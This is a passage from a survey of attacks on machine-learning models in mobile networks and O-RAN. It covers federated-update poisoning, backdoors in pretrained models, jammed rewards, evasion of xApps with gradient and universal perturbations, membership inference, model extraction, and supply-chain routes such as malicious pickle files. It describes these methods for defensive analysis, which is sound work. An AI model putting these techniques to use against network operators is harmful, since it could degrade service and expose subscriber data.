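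*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack on 100 base stations that jointly learned to forecast load from internet traffic records from Milan. Fake stations sent updates, exaggerated about tenfold, that pushed the global model back towards its initial state. When a tenth of the stations were fake, combining the updates by their median kept the average error at 0.258, compared with 0.211 without an attack. When a fifth were fake, the error reached 100, where the paper capped the scale, whether the server used the mean, the median, the trimmed mean or Krum.

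Their own defence discards outlying values of each parameter and gives less weight to those far from the average. It kept the error near normal against five other attacks, but against the fake stations the error was still 72. That is more than 300 times the normal error and would make the forecasts useless, although they present it as a sign of resilience. However, the attack may be harder than they suggest. Imitating a base station takes few resources, but the training server would also have to accept the imitation as a participant, and an operator that authenticates its stations could refuse it. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) also used the Milan data and found that its more robust method still lost accuracy as the share of malicious participants grew.

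*Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2025) simulated a more capable attacker, who controls the software on real stations. Twenty small cells jointly learned when to sleep, and the attacker had compromised three of them. In the mildest attack, the compromised cells turned high rewards into negative ones in about 5 percent of the training records. The other two attacks altered the model parameters directly. One used a generator network to produce fake parameters that resembled genuine ones. The other trained the compromised cells' local models to make the worst choices, with a penalty for differing too much from the global model.

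| Attack | Loss of throughput | Loss of energy efficiency | With Krum | With the best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed rewards | 10.2% | 3.9% | At least 95% of normal | Almost normal |
| Generated parameters | 36.5% | 28.7% | Hardly any recovery | About 95% of normal |
| Training for the worst choices | 69.3% | 79.5% | At most 75% of normal | At least 94% of normal |

The defence results for reversed rewards come from a harder test with five compromised cells. The abstract gives slightly different losses for the two parameter attacks, 34 and 77 percent, but the order is the same. Reversed rewards did less harm because the cells' remaining genuine data kept correcting the model, while nothing restrains an attacker who writes the parameters directly.

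Krum failed because realistic differences between cells spread the honest models out, which made the malicious ones hard to pick out. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave every cell the same traffic and the same number of phones, the honest models clustered together and the malicious ones stood apart. In a real network, an honest model from a cell beside a stadium might differ more from the other models than a careful attacker's model does.

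The defence that worked best against the two parameter attacks lets each cell decide whether to learn from the global model. Each cell keeps its own model and a separate copy of the global model, runs both on local data, and learns from the global model only if the two outputs are similar enough. This limits what any attack can do to an honest cell, but a cell with unusual local conditions may also reject useful knowledge from the others.

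The O-RAN catalogue is less helpful here because its entry on malicious federated updates attributes them to weaknesses in storing and transferring models, but a compromised station can send a bad update over a secure link. A dedicated standard may be coming, since ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists a draft on security requirements and measures for federated learning among the texts from its June meeting.

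### Poisoned source models in transfer learning

Transfer learning starts from a model that someone else has trained. A vendor might train a source model for handovers on data from many networks. An operator would then fine-tune it on a smaller set of its own records, often adjusting only the last few layers. An attacker who poisons the vendor's data can therefore affect operators whose own data is clean. Altering the finished model file is a different attack, because it doesn't interfere with the vendor's training.

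The O-RAN ALLIANCE lists poisoned source data and hidden backdoors separately, and backdoors seem more likely to survive fine-tuning. If the source model misjudges ordinary handovers, fine-tuning on the operator's data will correct some of those mistakes. But that data probably doesn't include the input that triggers a backdoor, so fine-tuning has no examples with which to correct the backdoor. The operator's tests would miss it for the same reason.

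Retraining more layers might weaken a backdoor, and so might pruning neurons that clean data rarely activates. Both add back some of the work that transfer learning was meant to save. Neither O-RAN entry gives an example from a network, so it is harder to judge how serious this threat is than with poisoned measurements or federated updates.

### Manipulated feedback

A model that learns from rewards can go wrong even if all its inputs are correct. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, simulated a base station that learns to divide radio capacity among three slices: mobile broadband, services that need very reliable, fast connections, and large numbers of simple sensors. The reward rises when the station serves a slice successfully and falls when a slice misses its guaranteed service level.

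An outside attacker can jam a network slice's transmissions, which makes the action the model chose look like a failure. The attacker can't change the model's inputs, because the base station keeps them internally. Phones send a short signal when a transmission fails, and the attacker can detect these signals without decoding them to learn when the jamming has worked. In the simulation, the attacker used this information to train its own model.

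The attacker could jam 5 of the station's 11 blocks of capacity at a time. Jamming broadband took all 5, while jamming both of the other slices took only 4. The attacker therefore concentrated on those two, and they missed their guarantees far more often than broadband did.

Much of this harm would have happened without any learning, since jamming disrupts service directly. The slow recovery after the jamming stopped is better evidence of poisoning. The station's reward took some time to return to normal, and the two targeted slices recovered more slowly than broadband. Part of this delay comes from the measurement, because the station evaluated each slice over its last 20 time slots, so old failures still counted until they passed out of that window.

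An attacker with direct access to the reward doesn't need a jammer. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) considers an attacker who knows the learning algorithm, waits until the model is performing well, and then shrinks its rewards or reverses their sign, so that the model learns to avoid its best actions. An operator could guard against either attack by comparing rewards with an independent measure of service and by pausing learning when it detects jamming.

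### When the model never stops learning

Sorting attacks by life-cycle stage works best when training ends before use begins. In the O-RAN design that Habler and colleagues describe, the component that runs a model and supplies its predictions also handles online learning. The same false report can therefore mislead the model when it makes a prediction (evasion) and later corrupt what it learns (poisoning). *KPI Poisoning* (2025) also notes this overlap for performance figures.

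In the cell-sleep example, an attack on a running model can also affect its retraining without further help from the attacker. Suppose the attacker uses evasion, sending false low readings that lead the model to switch the cell off. A cell that is off carries no traffic, so it now correctly reports a load of zero. If 100 of the next 1,000 reports come from the hours when the cell is off and the rest average 60 percent, the new mean is 54 percent. The retrained model will keep the cell off, although every report in its training data is genuine.

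A filter for false data can't catch this. The operator would have to record what the model was doing when each report came in and leave out data from the hours when the cell was off. It could also hold new data for a few days before training on it, and keep an older model to return to. The delay gives staff time to notice an attack, but it slows the model's response when traffic really changes.

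## How do attacks on a running model work in networks?

An inference-time attack targets a trained model while it is in use. Never retraining the model, which can protect it from poisoning, does not stop these attacks. The attacker may want to cause a wrong decision, learn a secret such as the model's training data, or slow the model's answers.

### How far a reading can move before the decision changes

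Suppose a network moves a phone to a neighbouring cell only when that cell's signal is more than 3 dB stronger than the serving cell's. The neighbour is 2 dB stronger, so the phone stays. If an attacker raises the neighbour's reading by 1.5 dB, the difference becomes 3.5 dB and the network moves the phone. One such move does little harm, because the new cell's signal really is stronger. But false readings could send many phones back and forth between cells, or into a cell that is already full.

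A robustness certificate is a proof that a decision stays the same for every change to the input up to a stated size. The decision to stay can't be certified for changes up to 2 dB, because a change of 1.5 dB reverses it. The difference is 1 dB below the threshold, so a certificate could cover changes of at most 1 dB. A 2 dB certificate would require a difference of at most 1 dB for a decision to stay and more than 5 dB for a decision to move. If the attacker can change both cells' readings by 2 dB each, the difference can shift by 4 dB, and those limits become −1 and 7 dB.

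A neural network has no single threshold to subtract from, so the proof takes more work. Failed attacks are no substitute, since the tester may just have searched badly. One method, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, is randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and takes the most common decision. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning decision comes up with probability at least $p$ (above one half), that decision holds for every change smaller than

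$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In the handover example, take noise of 2 dB on the difference. A noisy copy gives "stay" whenever the noise is below 1 dB, which happens 69 percent of the time. $\Phi^{-1}(0.69)$ is about 0.5, so $R$ is 1 dB, the same margin that subtraction gave. With a real model the defender has to estimate $p$ from samples, and the many runs cost time. Gajjar and colleagues left smoothing out of their tests for that reason and tried only defences that add no work when the model runs.

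A certificate shows that a decision is stable, but a stable decision can still be wrong. A model that always answers "stay" would get certificates of any size. The certified size also has to cover the changes an attacker can make. A phone with modified software can report any value the protocol allows, so a 2 dB certificate gives little protection if the phone can add 20 dB. The certificate is more useful against an attacker who has to keep changes small to avoid a detector.

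### A phone and a cell that mislead traffic steering

The signal classifier that Habler and colleagues fooled is part of the traffic-steering software in the O-RAN community's reference release. In the intended design, one xApp collects measurements and another checks every 10 milliseconds for phones with unusually poor service. A third predicts the service each flagged phone would get in nearby cells, and a fourth decides whether to move the phone.

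The attacker controls a phone and can falsify its measurements. They know which cell serves the phone and roughly what the software does. They aim to get good service while making it look poor. Enough false cases would flood the operator with alerts and waste capacity on handovers.

The release lacked the service predictor, so Habler and colleagues attacked only the anomaly detector's classifier, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. They had trained it on measurements from simulated phones, such as signal power, signal quality and throughput. The HopSkipJump attack started from one signal rated poor and one rated excellent. It tried points between the two until it found where the rating changed, then used further queries to estimate the boundary's direction. It moved along the boundary towards the excellent signal and stopped at a point that the classifier still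 rated poor.

Habler and colleagues show only this example and give no success rate or number of queries. It is also weaker evidence about AI because the experts' thresholds already define the correct rating. An operator could apply those thresholds directly and avoid this error, though a phone could still report false measurements. They catalogue 14 defences, from adversarial training (adding attack examples with correct labels to the training data) to separate detectors, but don't test any of them on this attack. The journal version, from April 2025, again describes a single demonstration on traffic steering.

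*Rogue Cell* tests an attack by a cell instead of a phone. When several companies share a network, an operator may earn money for each phone its cells serve, so it has a reason to make its own cell look good. The researchers connected a simulator with six cells and 50 moving phones to the O-RAN community's controller software, so that each steering decision changed the next round of measurements. The rogue cell trained a copy of the service predictor, used HopSkipJump on the copy to produce false measurements, and reported them as its own.

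The rogue cell served an average of 10.61 phones, compared with 4.27 when it was honest. This is an increase of 148.5 percent, which the paper misstates as "248.5% greater". When two cells cheated at once, the number of phones served by an honest neighbour fell from 14.34 to 7.23. These results are much stronger evidence than one misclassified signal because they include the effect on the network, but a cell also controls far more of the predictor's input than a phone does.

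The defence gives each cell an autoencoder that learns to reconstruct the cell's normal reports using a summary of the other cells. Badly reconstructed reports are suspect. The detector caught every malicious time window in the test, and its overall accuracy was 99.2 percent, compared with 87.3 percent for a simpler autoencoder. However, the malicious cell in these tests was trying to fool only the service predictor. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for reports that fool both.

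### A malicious xApp that rewrites the data

A third-party application on the controller can do more than a phone or a cell if it has permission to write to the shared database. *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023) was an early test of such an attack, on a simulated network and with no defence. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (Chiejina, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea with real radio transmissions between a phone, a base station and a jammer.

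The attacked xApp decides whether someone is jamming the phone's signal. If it detects a jammer, the base station adapts its modulation and coding to the worse conditions. Otherwise, the base station uses the fastest setting. One version of the xApp reads spectrograms, which are pictures of signal strength across time and frequency, and was trained and tested on 10,000 of them. The other reads four performance measurements: signal-to-noise ratio, bit rate, error rate, and the current modulation and coding scheme.

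The malicious xApp had white-box knowledge of the model and could overwrite its input in the database. It used the fast gradient sign method and five-step projected gradient descent to make jammed signals look clean. With changes of at most 0.1, the accuracy of the spectrogram model fell from 98 percent to zero, and that of the measurement model fell from 97.9 to 3.7 percent. These figures presumably cover only signals the attacker had altered, since disguising jammed signals would leave the clean ones correctly classified. The phone's throughput fell and its error rate rose. The fast gradient sign method did slightly more damage to the network, probably because it was fast enough to alter the newest data before the victim read it.

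Chiejina and colleagues defended the models with distillation. They first trained a "teacher" model whose output probabilities they softened by dividing the raw scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$:

$$P_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For example, raw scores of 4 and 0 give probabilities of 98 and 2 percent at $T=1$, but 60 and 40 percent at $T=10$. A "student" model of the same size then learnt from these softer probabilities. This is meant to make the model smoother, so that an attacker has less of a gradient to follow. Under attack, the distilled models reached 96 percent accuracy on spectrograms and 98.3 percent on measurements. Adversarial training did worse, but the comparison was hardly fair because its extra examples all used a change of 0.02, a fifth of the largest change in the attack.

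There was already reason to distrust distillation, because Carlini and Wagner had defeated it on images in 2017 with a stronger attack. Chiejina and colleagues list that attack as future work. An attacker can also avoid the distilled model's gradient by computing one on a copy of the model, as Gajjar and colleagues did in 2025 against the same kind of jamming detector.

Their malicious xApp, which trained its copies on the victim's inputs and decisions alone, also had to be fast. With an accurate copy based on a large image model, DenseNet, computing a change for each new spectrogram took 4 seconds, so 87.5 percent of the spectrograms reached the victim unaltered. They therefore prepared a universal perturbation, a single change $u$ that works on most inputs $x$:

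$$\Pr\big(C(x+u)\neq C(x)\big)\ge 1-\zeta\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert u\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$$

$C$ is the classifier and $\zeta$ is the share of inputs on which the attack may fail. To build $u$, the attacker goes through recorded inputs one by one. Whenever the current $u$ fails to change the decision on an input, the attacker adds the smallest extra change that would, then shrinks the total back within $\varepsilon$. Once $u$ is built, the malicious xApp only has to add it to each new input.

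The table shows the jamming detector's accuracy on spectrograms under different attacks. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the largest change to any value, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Limit $\varepsilon$ | Victim's own design, new change for each input | Victim's own design, universal change | DenseNet copy, universal change | MobileNet copy, universal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.0% | 90.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
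| 0.3 | 3.0% | 60.3% | 74.5% | 84.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 35.8% | 37.3% | 59.8% |

At the largest limit, not knowing the victim's design weakened the attack very little. Having to prepare one change for all inputs weakened it much more. At 0.1, the universal change from the DenseNet copy had almost no effect, whereas Chiejina and colleagues had reduced accuracy to zero. A change of 0.5 is large, and a simple check on the database might detect it.

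Their other target was an rApp that saves power by switching off extra cells when demand is low. They trained and tested it on 40 days of load data from a real city network. At the 0.5 limit, the best universal change caused a wrong decision in 90 percent of cases and the specific one the attacker wanted in 69 percent. In an emulated network, the attacker switched off two of six extra cells at a busy hour, and throughput dropped because those cells' users crowded into the remaining coverage cell. Time matters less for an rApp, but the universal change was still useful because computing separate changes for 500 inputs took almost half an hour, which would be impractical for thousands of cells.

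Adversarial training worked better than distillation against these attacks, reversing the earlier result. To beat distillation, the attacker had to increase the average change to the jamming detector's input by only 0.05. Adversarial training with seven sizes of change raised the required increase to 0.16, though the attack still succeeded. This result may overstate the benefit of adversarial training, because the defender generated the extra examples with the same DenseNet model that the attacker used. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) warns that models can overfit to the attacks they have seen and become weaker against new ones. Limiting write access to the database looks like the better defence, since it prevents this attack instead of making it harder.

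Descriptions of these experiments name the attack inconsistently. Gajjar and colleagues call theirs both evasion and "data poisoning via inference data access", and *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) describes the xApp of Chiejina and colleagues as poisoning data. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* distinguishes evasion from poisoning. The distinction matters in practice because the malicious xApp altered only live inputs, so someone who read "poisoning" and checked the training data would find nothing wrong.

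### Small steps that hide an anomaly

Many network models track measurements over time and flag sudden changes, so they can miss the small, smooth alterations that ETSI's telecom report warns about. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a phone's traffic rises by more than 10 Mbit/s in a minute. A hijacked phone that jumps from 5 to 50 Mbit/s within a minute triggers the alarm, but if the attacker adds 9 Mbit/s each minute, the phone reaches 50 Mbit/s after five minutes without triggering it.

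In general, the attacker looks for changes $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T$ to a series $x_1,\dots,x_T$ that satisfy

$$A(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_t+\delta_t)<\tau\quad\text{and}\quad|\delta_t-\delta_{t-1}|\le s\quad\text{for every } t$$

where $A$ is the detector's anomaly score, $\tau$ is the alarm threshold and $s$ is the largest step that still looks smooth. The limit applies to each step and not to the total, so the series can end up far from normal.

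A second check against a fixed baseline would catch the hijacked phone, because 50 is far above 5 however it got there. But it would also flag customers who have simply started to use more data. If the baseline follows recent traffic to avoid those false alarms, an attacker can gradually shift it. Rules that combine several time windows involve a similar trade-off. In *Rogue Cell*, judging a whole sequence of windows removed the false alarms but missed some malicious activity. If a rule requires every window to look wrong, a rogue cell could presumably evade it by sending an honest report now and then.

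The attacker also has to keep the traffic valid. *SAGE-5GC* (2026) studies detectors that watch control messages in the 5G core. It lets the attacker change only features that a real sender could alter without breaking the protocol, and related features must change together. The paper tests both random changes and adaptive ones that need no knowledge of the model.

### Misleading a model with a radio signal

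Some models take the radio signal as input, for instance to recognise its modulation or choose the direction of a beam. An attacker can try to mislead them by transmitting. *Network and Physical Layer Attacks and Countermeasures to AI-Enabled 6G O-RAN* (Rahman, Abdalla and colleagues, 2021) outlines how the fast gradient sign method could divert a beam. The main obstacle it identifies is that the attacker needs access to the model.

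Even with that access, the attacker doesn't control what reaches the receiver. In a simplified form, the received signal is

$$r=h_s x+h_a\delta+n$$

where $x$ is the genuine transmission, $\delta$ is the attacker's, $n$ is noise, and $h_s$ and $h_a$ describe what the two radio paths do to each signal's strength and phase. At 3.5 GHz the wavelength is about 8.6 centimetres. If the attacker's path becomes 4.3 centimetres longer, $\delta$ arrives upside down and may push the model towards the correct answer. A practical attack therefore needs a $\delta$ that works on average over many possible paths and delays, within the transmitter's power limit:

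$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{h_a,n}\big[L(f_\theta(h_s x+h_a\delta+n),\,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\le P$$

The power limit $P$ replaces $\varepsilon$. The fair comparison is with ordinary jamming at the same power, because an adversarial signal is only interesting if it does more harm than noise would.

Researchers have attacked running models without access to their internals. Gajjar and colleagues cite RAFA, a 2023 attack in which specially designed waveforms caused wireless classifiers to make mistakes. However, attacks can do considerably less damage when they are sent over the radio. According to *Rogue Cell*'s summary of *Enhancing O-RAN Security*, altering the phones' measurements directly cut coverage by up to 50 percent, while jamming cut it by up to 25 percent.

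### Changing the answer after the model has given it

Suppose the handover model correctly decides that a phone should stay on its current cell. The decision then goes to the base station as a message, and an attacker who can alter that message can change "stay" to "move". A robustness certificate doesn't prevent this, because the attacker changes the decision after the model has correctly produced it.

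Attackers can do this at the E2 interface, which connects the near-real-time RIC to the base station. *Rogue Cell* describes work by Groen and colleagues, who showed that an attacker in the middle of this connection could send false measurements to the RIC and false control commands to the base station.

Messages inside the controller are also open to attack. Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues (2024) consider a traffic-steering system made up of one rApp and five xApps in *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC*. The xApps find each other through routing tables, and earlier research found that the controller did not check who sent a new table. A malicious xApp could therefore send a false table that directs requests for service predictions to an impostor. The steering xApp would still work correctly, but it would base its decision on invented predictions. Dayaratne and colleagues didn't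 run this attack on their system, though they build on published demonstrations of the weaknesses.

An attacker can also misuse the controller's authority without deceiving any model. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* describes an attack that uses the RIC to send customers' traffic down a route that leads nowhere. In an operator's logs, this might look like a bad decision by a steering model.

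Most of the defences here come from ordinary security. The base station can reject commands without a valid signature and values outside a permitted range. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* also describes runtime attestation, which compares a running application with a trusted reference copy. This would detect changes to the steering xApp, but not changes to its messages on the way out. It would also miss an application that was malicious from the start.

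### Learning secrets from a model's outputs

Membership inference works because models usually fit their training records more closely than new ones. A handover model might be 99 percent confident about a record it was trained on and 80 percent confident about a similar new one. In the standard method that Habler and colleagues describe, the attacker uses their own data to train "shadow" models, and so knows which records each one was trained on. The attacker then learns how the outputs for training records differ from those for other records, and uses this difference to infer which records the target was trained on. This requires the target's confidence scores and some knowledge of its training data. In a network, a successful attack could reveal that a certain phone had used a certain cell.

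A membership inference attack reveals less when few of the candidate records were in the training data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate records were in the training data. An attack that recognises 60 percent of these members and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other records would flag 60 members and 990 non-members, so only about 6 percent of the flagged records would be members.

In a 2022 study, Shi and Sagduyu successfully used membership inference against deep-learning classifiers for wireless signals. The evidence for traffic steering is weaker. Dayaratne and colleagues propose that a malicious xApp could search the shared database for leftover training data, or alter one user's records and watch how the steering changes, but they tested neither method. Searching the database amounts to reading the data directly, so access controls would be the right defence. Altering records would be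 unreliable because steering decisions also change with the load on the cells.

Differential privacy limits membership inference with a guarantee, much as a certificate limits evasion. It adds noise during training so that one record has little effect on the finished model. For two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, the training method $M$ must satisfy, for every set $S$ of possible models,

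$$\Pr(M(D)\in S)\le e^{b}\,\Pr(M(D')\in S)$$

The privacy budget $b$ sets the strength of the protection. With $b=1$, an attack that wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members can recognise at most 2.7 percent of members. But a phone contributes many records to a handover dataset. If it contributes ten, its total budget grows to $10b$ and the guarantee becomes almost worthless, so an operator should set the budget per subscriber rather than per record. A smaller budget requires more noise, which lowers accuracy.

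Model inversion is another name for data reconstruction. With white-box access, the attacker adjusts an invented input until the model strongly assigns it to a chosen class. With only confidence scores, the attacker can train a second network to turn scores back into inputs. Habler and colleagues suggest that this could expose the times when a phone had poor service. They review the methods but do not test them on network data. An invented input that represents a whole class also may not match any one customer. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* also identifies a commercial risk, since predictions can reveal how an operator optimises its network.

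Of the three attacks, model extraction has the best evidence on network data, because Gajjar and colleagues had to copy models for their evasion attacks. Their best copy matched the jamming detector's output on 99.6 percent of spectrograms, and most of their copies of the power-saving model matched its output more than 99 percent of the time. Hiding the models' confidence scores would not have prevented the copying.

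Two models can agree on almost all ordinary data and still behave differently on other inputs. Two copies of the power-saving model agreed with the original 99.6 and 99.4 percent of the time, but when the attacker used each copy to prepare a universal change, one change produced the intended wrong decision 69 percent of the time and the other only 32 percent. Either copy might satisfy a thief who wants to avoid the cost of developing a model. Watermarking, one of the defences that Habler and colleagues list, can help the owner prove the theft afterwards but doesn't prevent it.

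### Making the model slow or expensive to run

Some energy-latency attacks exploit chips that save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero. The attacker searches for inputs that leave few zeros inside the neural network. With white-box access, the attacker can use the gradient to guide the search. Without that access, the attacker can try many inputs, measure how long each takes, then keep the slowest and recombine them. Habler and colleagues note that an attacker could also develop the inputs on a substitute model.

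A phone owner could hardly measure the delay of a model inside the network, but an xApp on the same controller might. Timings that Chiejina and colleagues published suggest that it would be hard to make the controller miss its one-second deadline by slowing the model. Their spectrogram system took 546 milliseconds for a complete cycle, of which the model took only 44. The model would have to take more than 11 times as long to push the cycle past one second, and the version that read four measurements would have to take about 400 times as long. Half of the spectrogram cycle was spent moving radio samples from the base station to the controller, so congesting that link would be a more promising attack. Language models are more exposed to slowdown attacks because the amount of computation they do depends on the length of their input and output.

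An attacker can also exhaust the controller without involving the model's calculations. Dayaratne and colleagues describe a malicious xApp that floods the message router with subscription requests, or sends more contradictory steering requests than the conflict-resolution component can handle. These are ordinary denial-of-service attacks, even though they disrupt an AI service.

An attacker who wants to waste an operator's energy would probably waste more through evasion than by making the model itself use more power. Chips that run a small model use little power compared with a cell's radio equipment, and false high load readings would make a power-saving rApp keep that equipment on all night.

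## How can a model be compromised through its suppliers or its delivery?

A supply-chain attack reaches a model through something its developer or operator got from others, such as a dataset, a software library or a chip. The attacker needs no phone, transmitter or application in the network, because the operator installs the compromised product. One attack on a popular supplier can reach many operators. GCSCC (2026), a cyber security research centre at Oxford, found that organisations increasingly depend on open-source libraries, cloud services and models they don't control. This makes it hard to trace where a component came from and who is accountable for it.

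### From the supplier to the network

The O-RAN ALLIANCE catalogue lists six supply-chain threats (SC-01 to SC-06). Three of its model poisoning entries (MP-01 to MP-03) are also relevant because they concern changes to a model's parameters or code. The table orders these entries by stage for a handover model, from training data to maintenance.

| Step | What an attacker can alter | O-RAN entry |
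|---|---|---|
| Buying data | Records or labels in a dataset | SC-01 |
| Training | The learning code | MP-03 |
| Obtaining a pretrained model | What the model has learnt, or code hidden in its file | SC-02, SC-03 |
| Building the software | Third-party libraries | SC-06 |
| Storing and delivering the model | The parameter file or the code that runs the model | MP-01, MP-02 |
| Running it on an accelerator | The chip or its firmware | SC-04 |
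| Maintaining it | Whatever the maintenance interface can change | SC-05 |

A doctored dataset has the same effect as other poisoned data, but the attacker doesn't have to get false records past the operator's collection system. Altered training code is harder to find by inspecting the data. For example, a training script could reverse some labels as it reads them, leaving the dataset on disk correct.

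A pretrained model can contain malicious code or a learned backdoor, and the O-RAN catalogue doesn't separate them clearly. Its SC-03 entry is titled "Backdoor via Supply Chain" but describes dormant malicious code that an attacker can activate remotely. Such code runs on the computer that loads the model and can steal that computer's data. A malware scanner might find the code but would not find a learned backdoor, which is only a pattern in the model's parameters.

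Attackers can hide malicious code in model files. Pickle, a common format for saving Python objects, lets a file include instructions that run when a program loads it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and that others were still appearing in early 2025. Keras, a library for building neural networks, now has a safe mode to protect against a similar weakness, but it still uses the old, vulnerable code to load files from older versions, so an attacker can supply a file in the old format. Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, keep out hidden code, but they don't keep out backdoors the model learned in training.

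Libraries can bring malicious code into a vendor's software even if its own developers made no mistakes. Smith and Ingram describe a late 2022 attack on users of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. An attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software. PyTorch kept a genuine component with the same name in a separate store, but the standard installer gave priority to PyPI. Some people who installed the development version of PyTorch therefore received the attacker's package, which sent out user names, system files and the contents of home directories.

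O-RAN software has similar dependencies. *ORCA* (Klement, Brighente and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Thimmaraju and colleagues of supply-chain risk in two large near-real-time RIC implementations. The study's dependency analysis suggested that attackers could exploit the controller through its O-RAN interfaces. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's catalogue also has two entries on open-source code, both outside its AI part. One describes a trusted developer who deliberately adds a few malicious lines to a shared component, which other teams then adopt because their tests don't detect the change.

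None of the six supply-chain entries covers model conversion, which is a significant gap for networks. Engineers often train a model on powerful servers and then store its parameters less precisely so that it can run on a smaller device. Suppose a toy model gives two neighbouring cells weights of 0.49 and 0.51, so that they count almost equally. If the conversion rounds to whole numbers, the weights become 0 and 1, and the first cell no longer affects the output. Real conversions usually allow many more values, but small changes to millions of parameters can add up. Smith and Ingram cite several studies in which attackers prepared a model so that conversion activated the harmful behaviour. An operator would have to test the converted model to find this, because the original would behave normally.

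An attacker who can reach the finished model doesn't need to interfere with training. MP-02, for example, covers changes to the code that uses the parameters. Suppose a handover model triggers a handover when its total score is above zero. An attacker who changed "above" to "below" in the code would reverse every decision without changing any parameters, so a check on the parameter file alone would miss the attack.

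An accelerator, a chip that speeds up a model's calculations, can corrupt a model after all the file checks have passed. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit turns a parameter of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's entry on compromised chips, SC-04, doesn't list accelerator firmware among the affected assets, though its energy-latency entries do. A chip supplier searching the catalogue by asset could therefore miss the main AI entry on hardware tampering. Entries outside the AI part cover altered firmware and accelerators that fail to clear their memory between tasks, which can leak data or cause wrong results.

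An attacker can use maintenance interfaces to replace a model that arrived intact. The O-RAN ALLIANCE is still developing these interfaces, and in July 2026 it announced changes to the programming interface for deploying models and a new use case for storing them. Its rules for R1, the interface concerned, require each side to authenticate the other and requests to be authorised. These checks would stop an attacker without credentials from installing a handover model, but not one who had stolen the credentials of an authorised application.

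### Three routes to a phone

ETSI's telecom report also gives the steps for delivering a model to a phone by control-plane, user-plane and hybrid routes. In each route, the model comes from an application function, a server that may be outside the operator's core network.

In the control-plane procedure, the application function sends the chosen model to the core over a secure channel they have already set up. The core derives a key from the security context that already protects the phone's signalling. It uses this key to encrypt the model and to protect it from alteration and replay, in which an attacker resends a recorded message. The core then sends the model to the phone, which verifies it and uses it subject to any conditions of use. Finally, the application function receives confirmation that the transfer worked.

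Sending a 10-megabyte model to 1,000 phones this way would add 10 gigabytes to channels meant for short control messages. The core also handles the model before encrypting it for the phone, so the operator can inspect the model, but a dishonest employee can replace it.

In the user-plane procedure, the sender requests a key tied to information about the circumstances of use. It protects the model with this key and sends the protected model as ordinary data traffic. The phone then verifies the model and uses it, with no final confirmation step. If the protection runs end to end, only the phone and the application function hold the keys. An operator can easily outsource this route, but ETSI says it doesn't fully support the various ways companies may own or look after a model.

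The hybrid procedure gets its keys through the control plane. It can use existing 3GPP methods (GBA or AKMA) that derive a key for an application from the phone's subscription credentials. The application function receives the key, uses it to protect the model, and normally sends the model over the user plane. The phone verifies the model, and a confirmation returns over the control plane.

| | Control plane | User plane | Hybrid |
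|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys | Phone and core | Phone and application function, if protection is end to end | Phone and application function, with keys from the operator's system |
| Model size | Small models only | Large models | Large models |
| Protection | The operator's signalling security | Security chosen by the application's provider | Keys from the control plane, applied to user-plane traffic |
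| Operator control | Full | Little | Shared with the model's owner |

The hybrid looks like the best choice for a large handover model, because the operator can refuse to issue a key to a supplier it doesn't trust. But the phone's home operator, the operator currently serving it and the model's owner or custodian share control, so they would need to agree on who may approve or withdraw a model. All three procedures protect the model only on its way to the phone, so if the application function sends a model with a backdoor, the phone will receive it with the backdoor intact.

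### What a signature establishes

A digital signature can protect a model over a longer part of its journey. The supplier first computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash is always 256 bits long, and changing one parameter produces a completely different result. The supplier then signs the hash with a private key:

$$s=\mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(H(m)\big)$$

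Here $m$ is the model file, $H$ is the hash function, $k$ is the supplier's private key and $s$ is the signature. The recipient hashes the file it received and checks the result against $s$ using the supplier's public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the supplier's private key signed this file, and nobody has changed it since. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, presents model signing as a foundation for trust between the companies that produce models and those that use them.

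ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) sets out a signing procedure for application packages, such as an xApp with its model:

1. The vendor delivers the package with its signature and certificate.
2. The operator installs a trusted root certificate in advance, separately from the package, so that it can check the vendor's certificate.
3. After receiving the package, the operator computes new hashes and compares them with the signed ones.
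4. The operator adds its own signature, which covers both the package and the vendor's signature, and places the package in its catalogue.
5. When the application starts, the system checks both signatures.

The operator's signature stops anyone from simply installing a genuine package that the operator never accepted. The vendor must also sign each part of the package, so a change to the code would be as visible as a change to the parameters.

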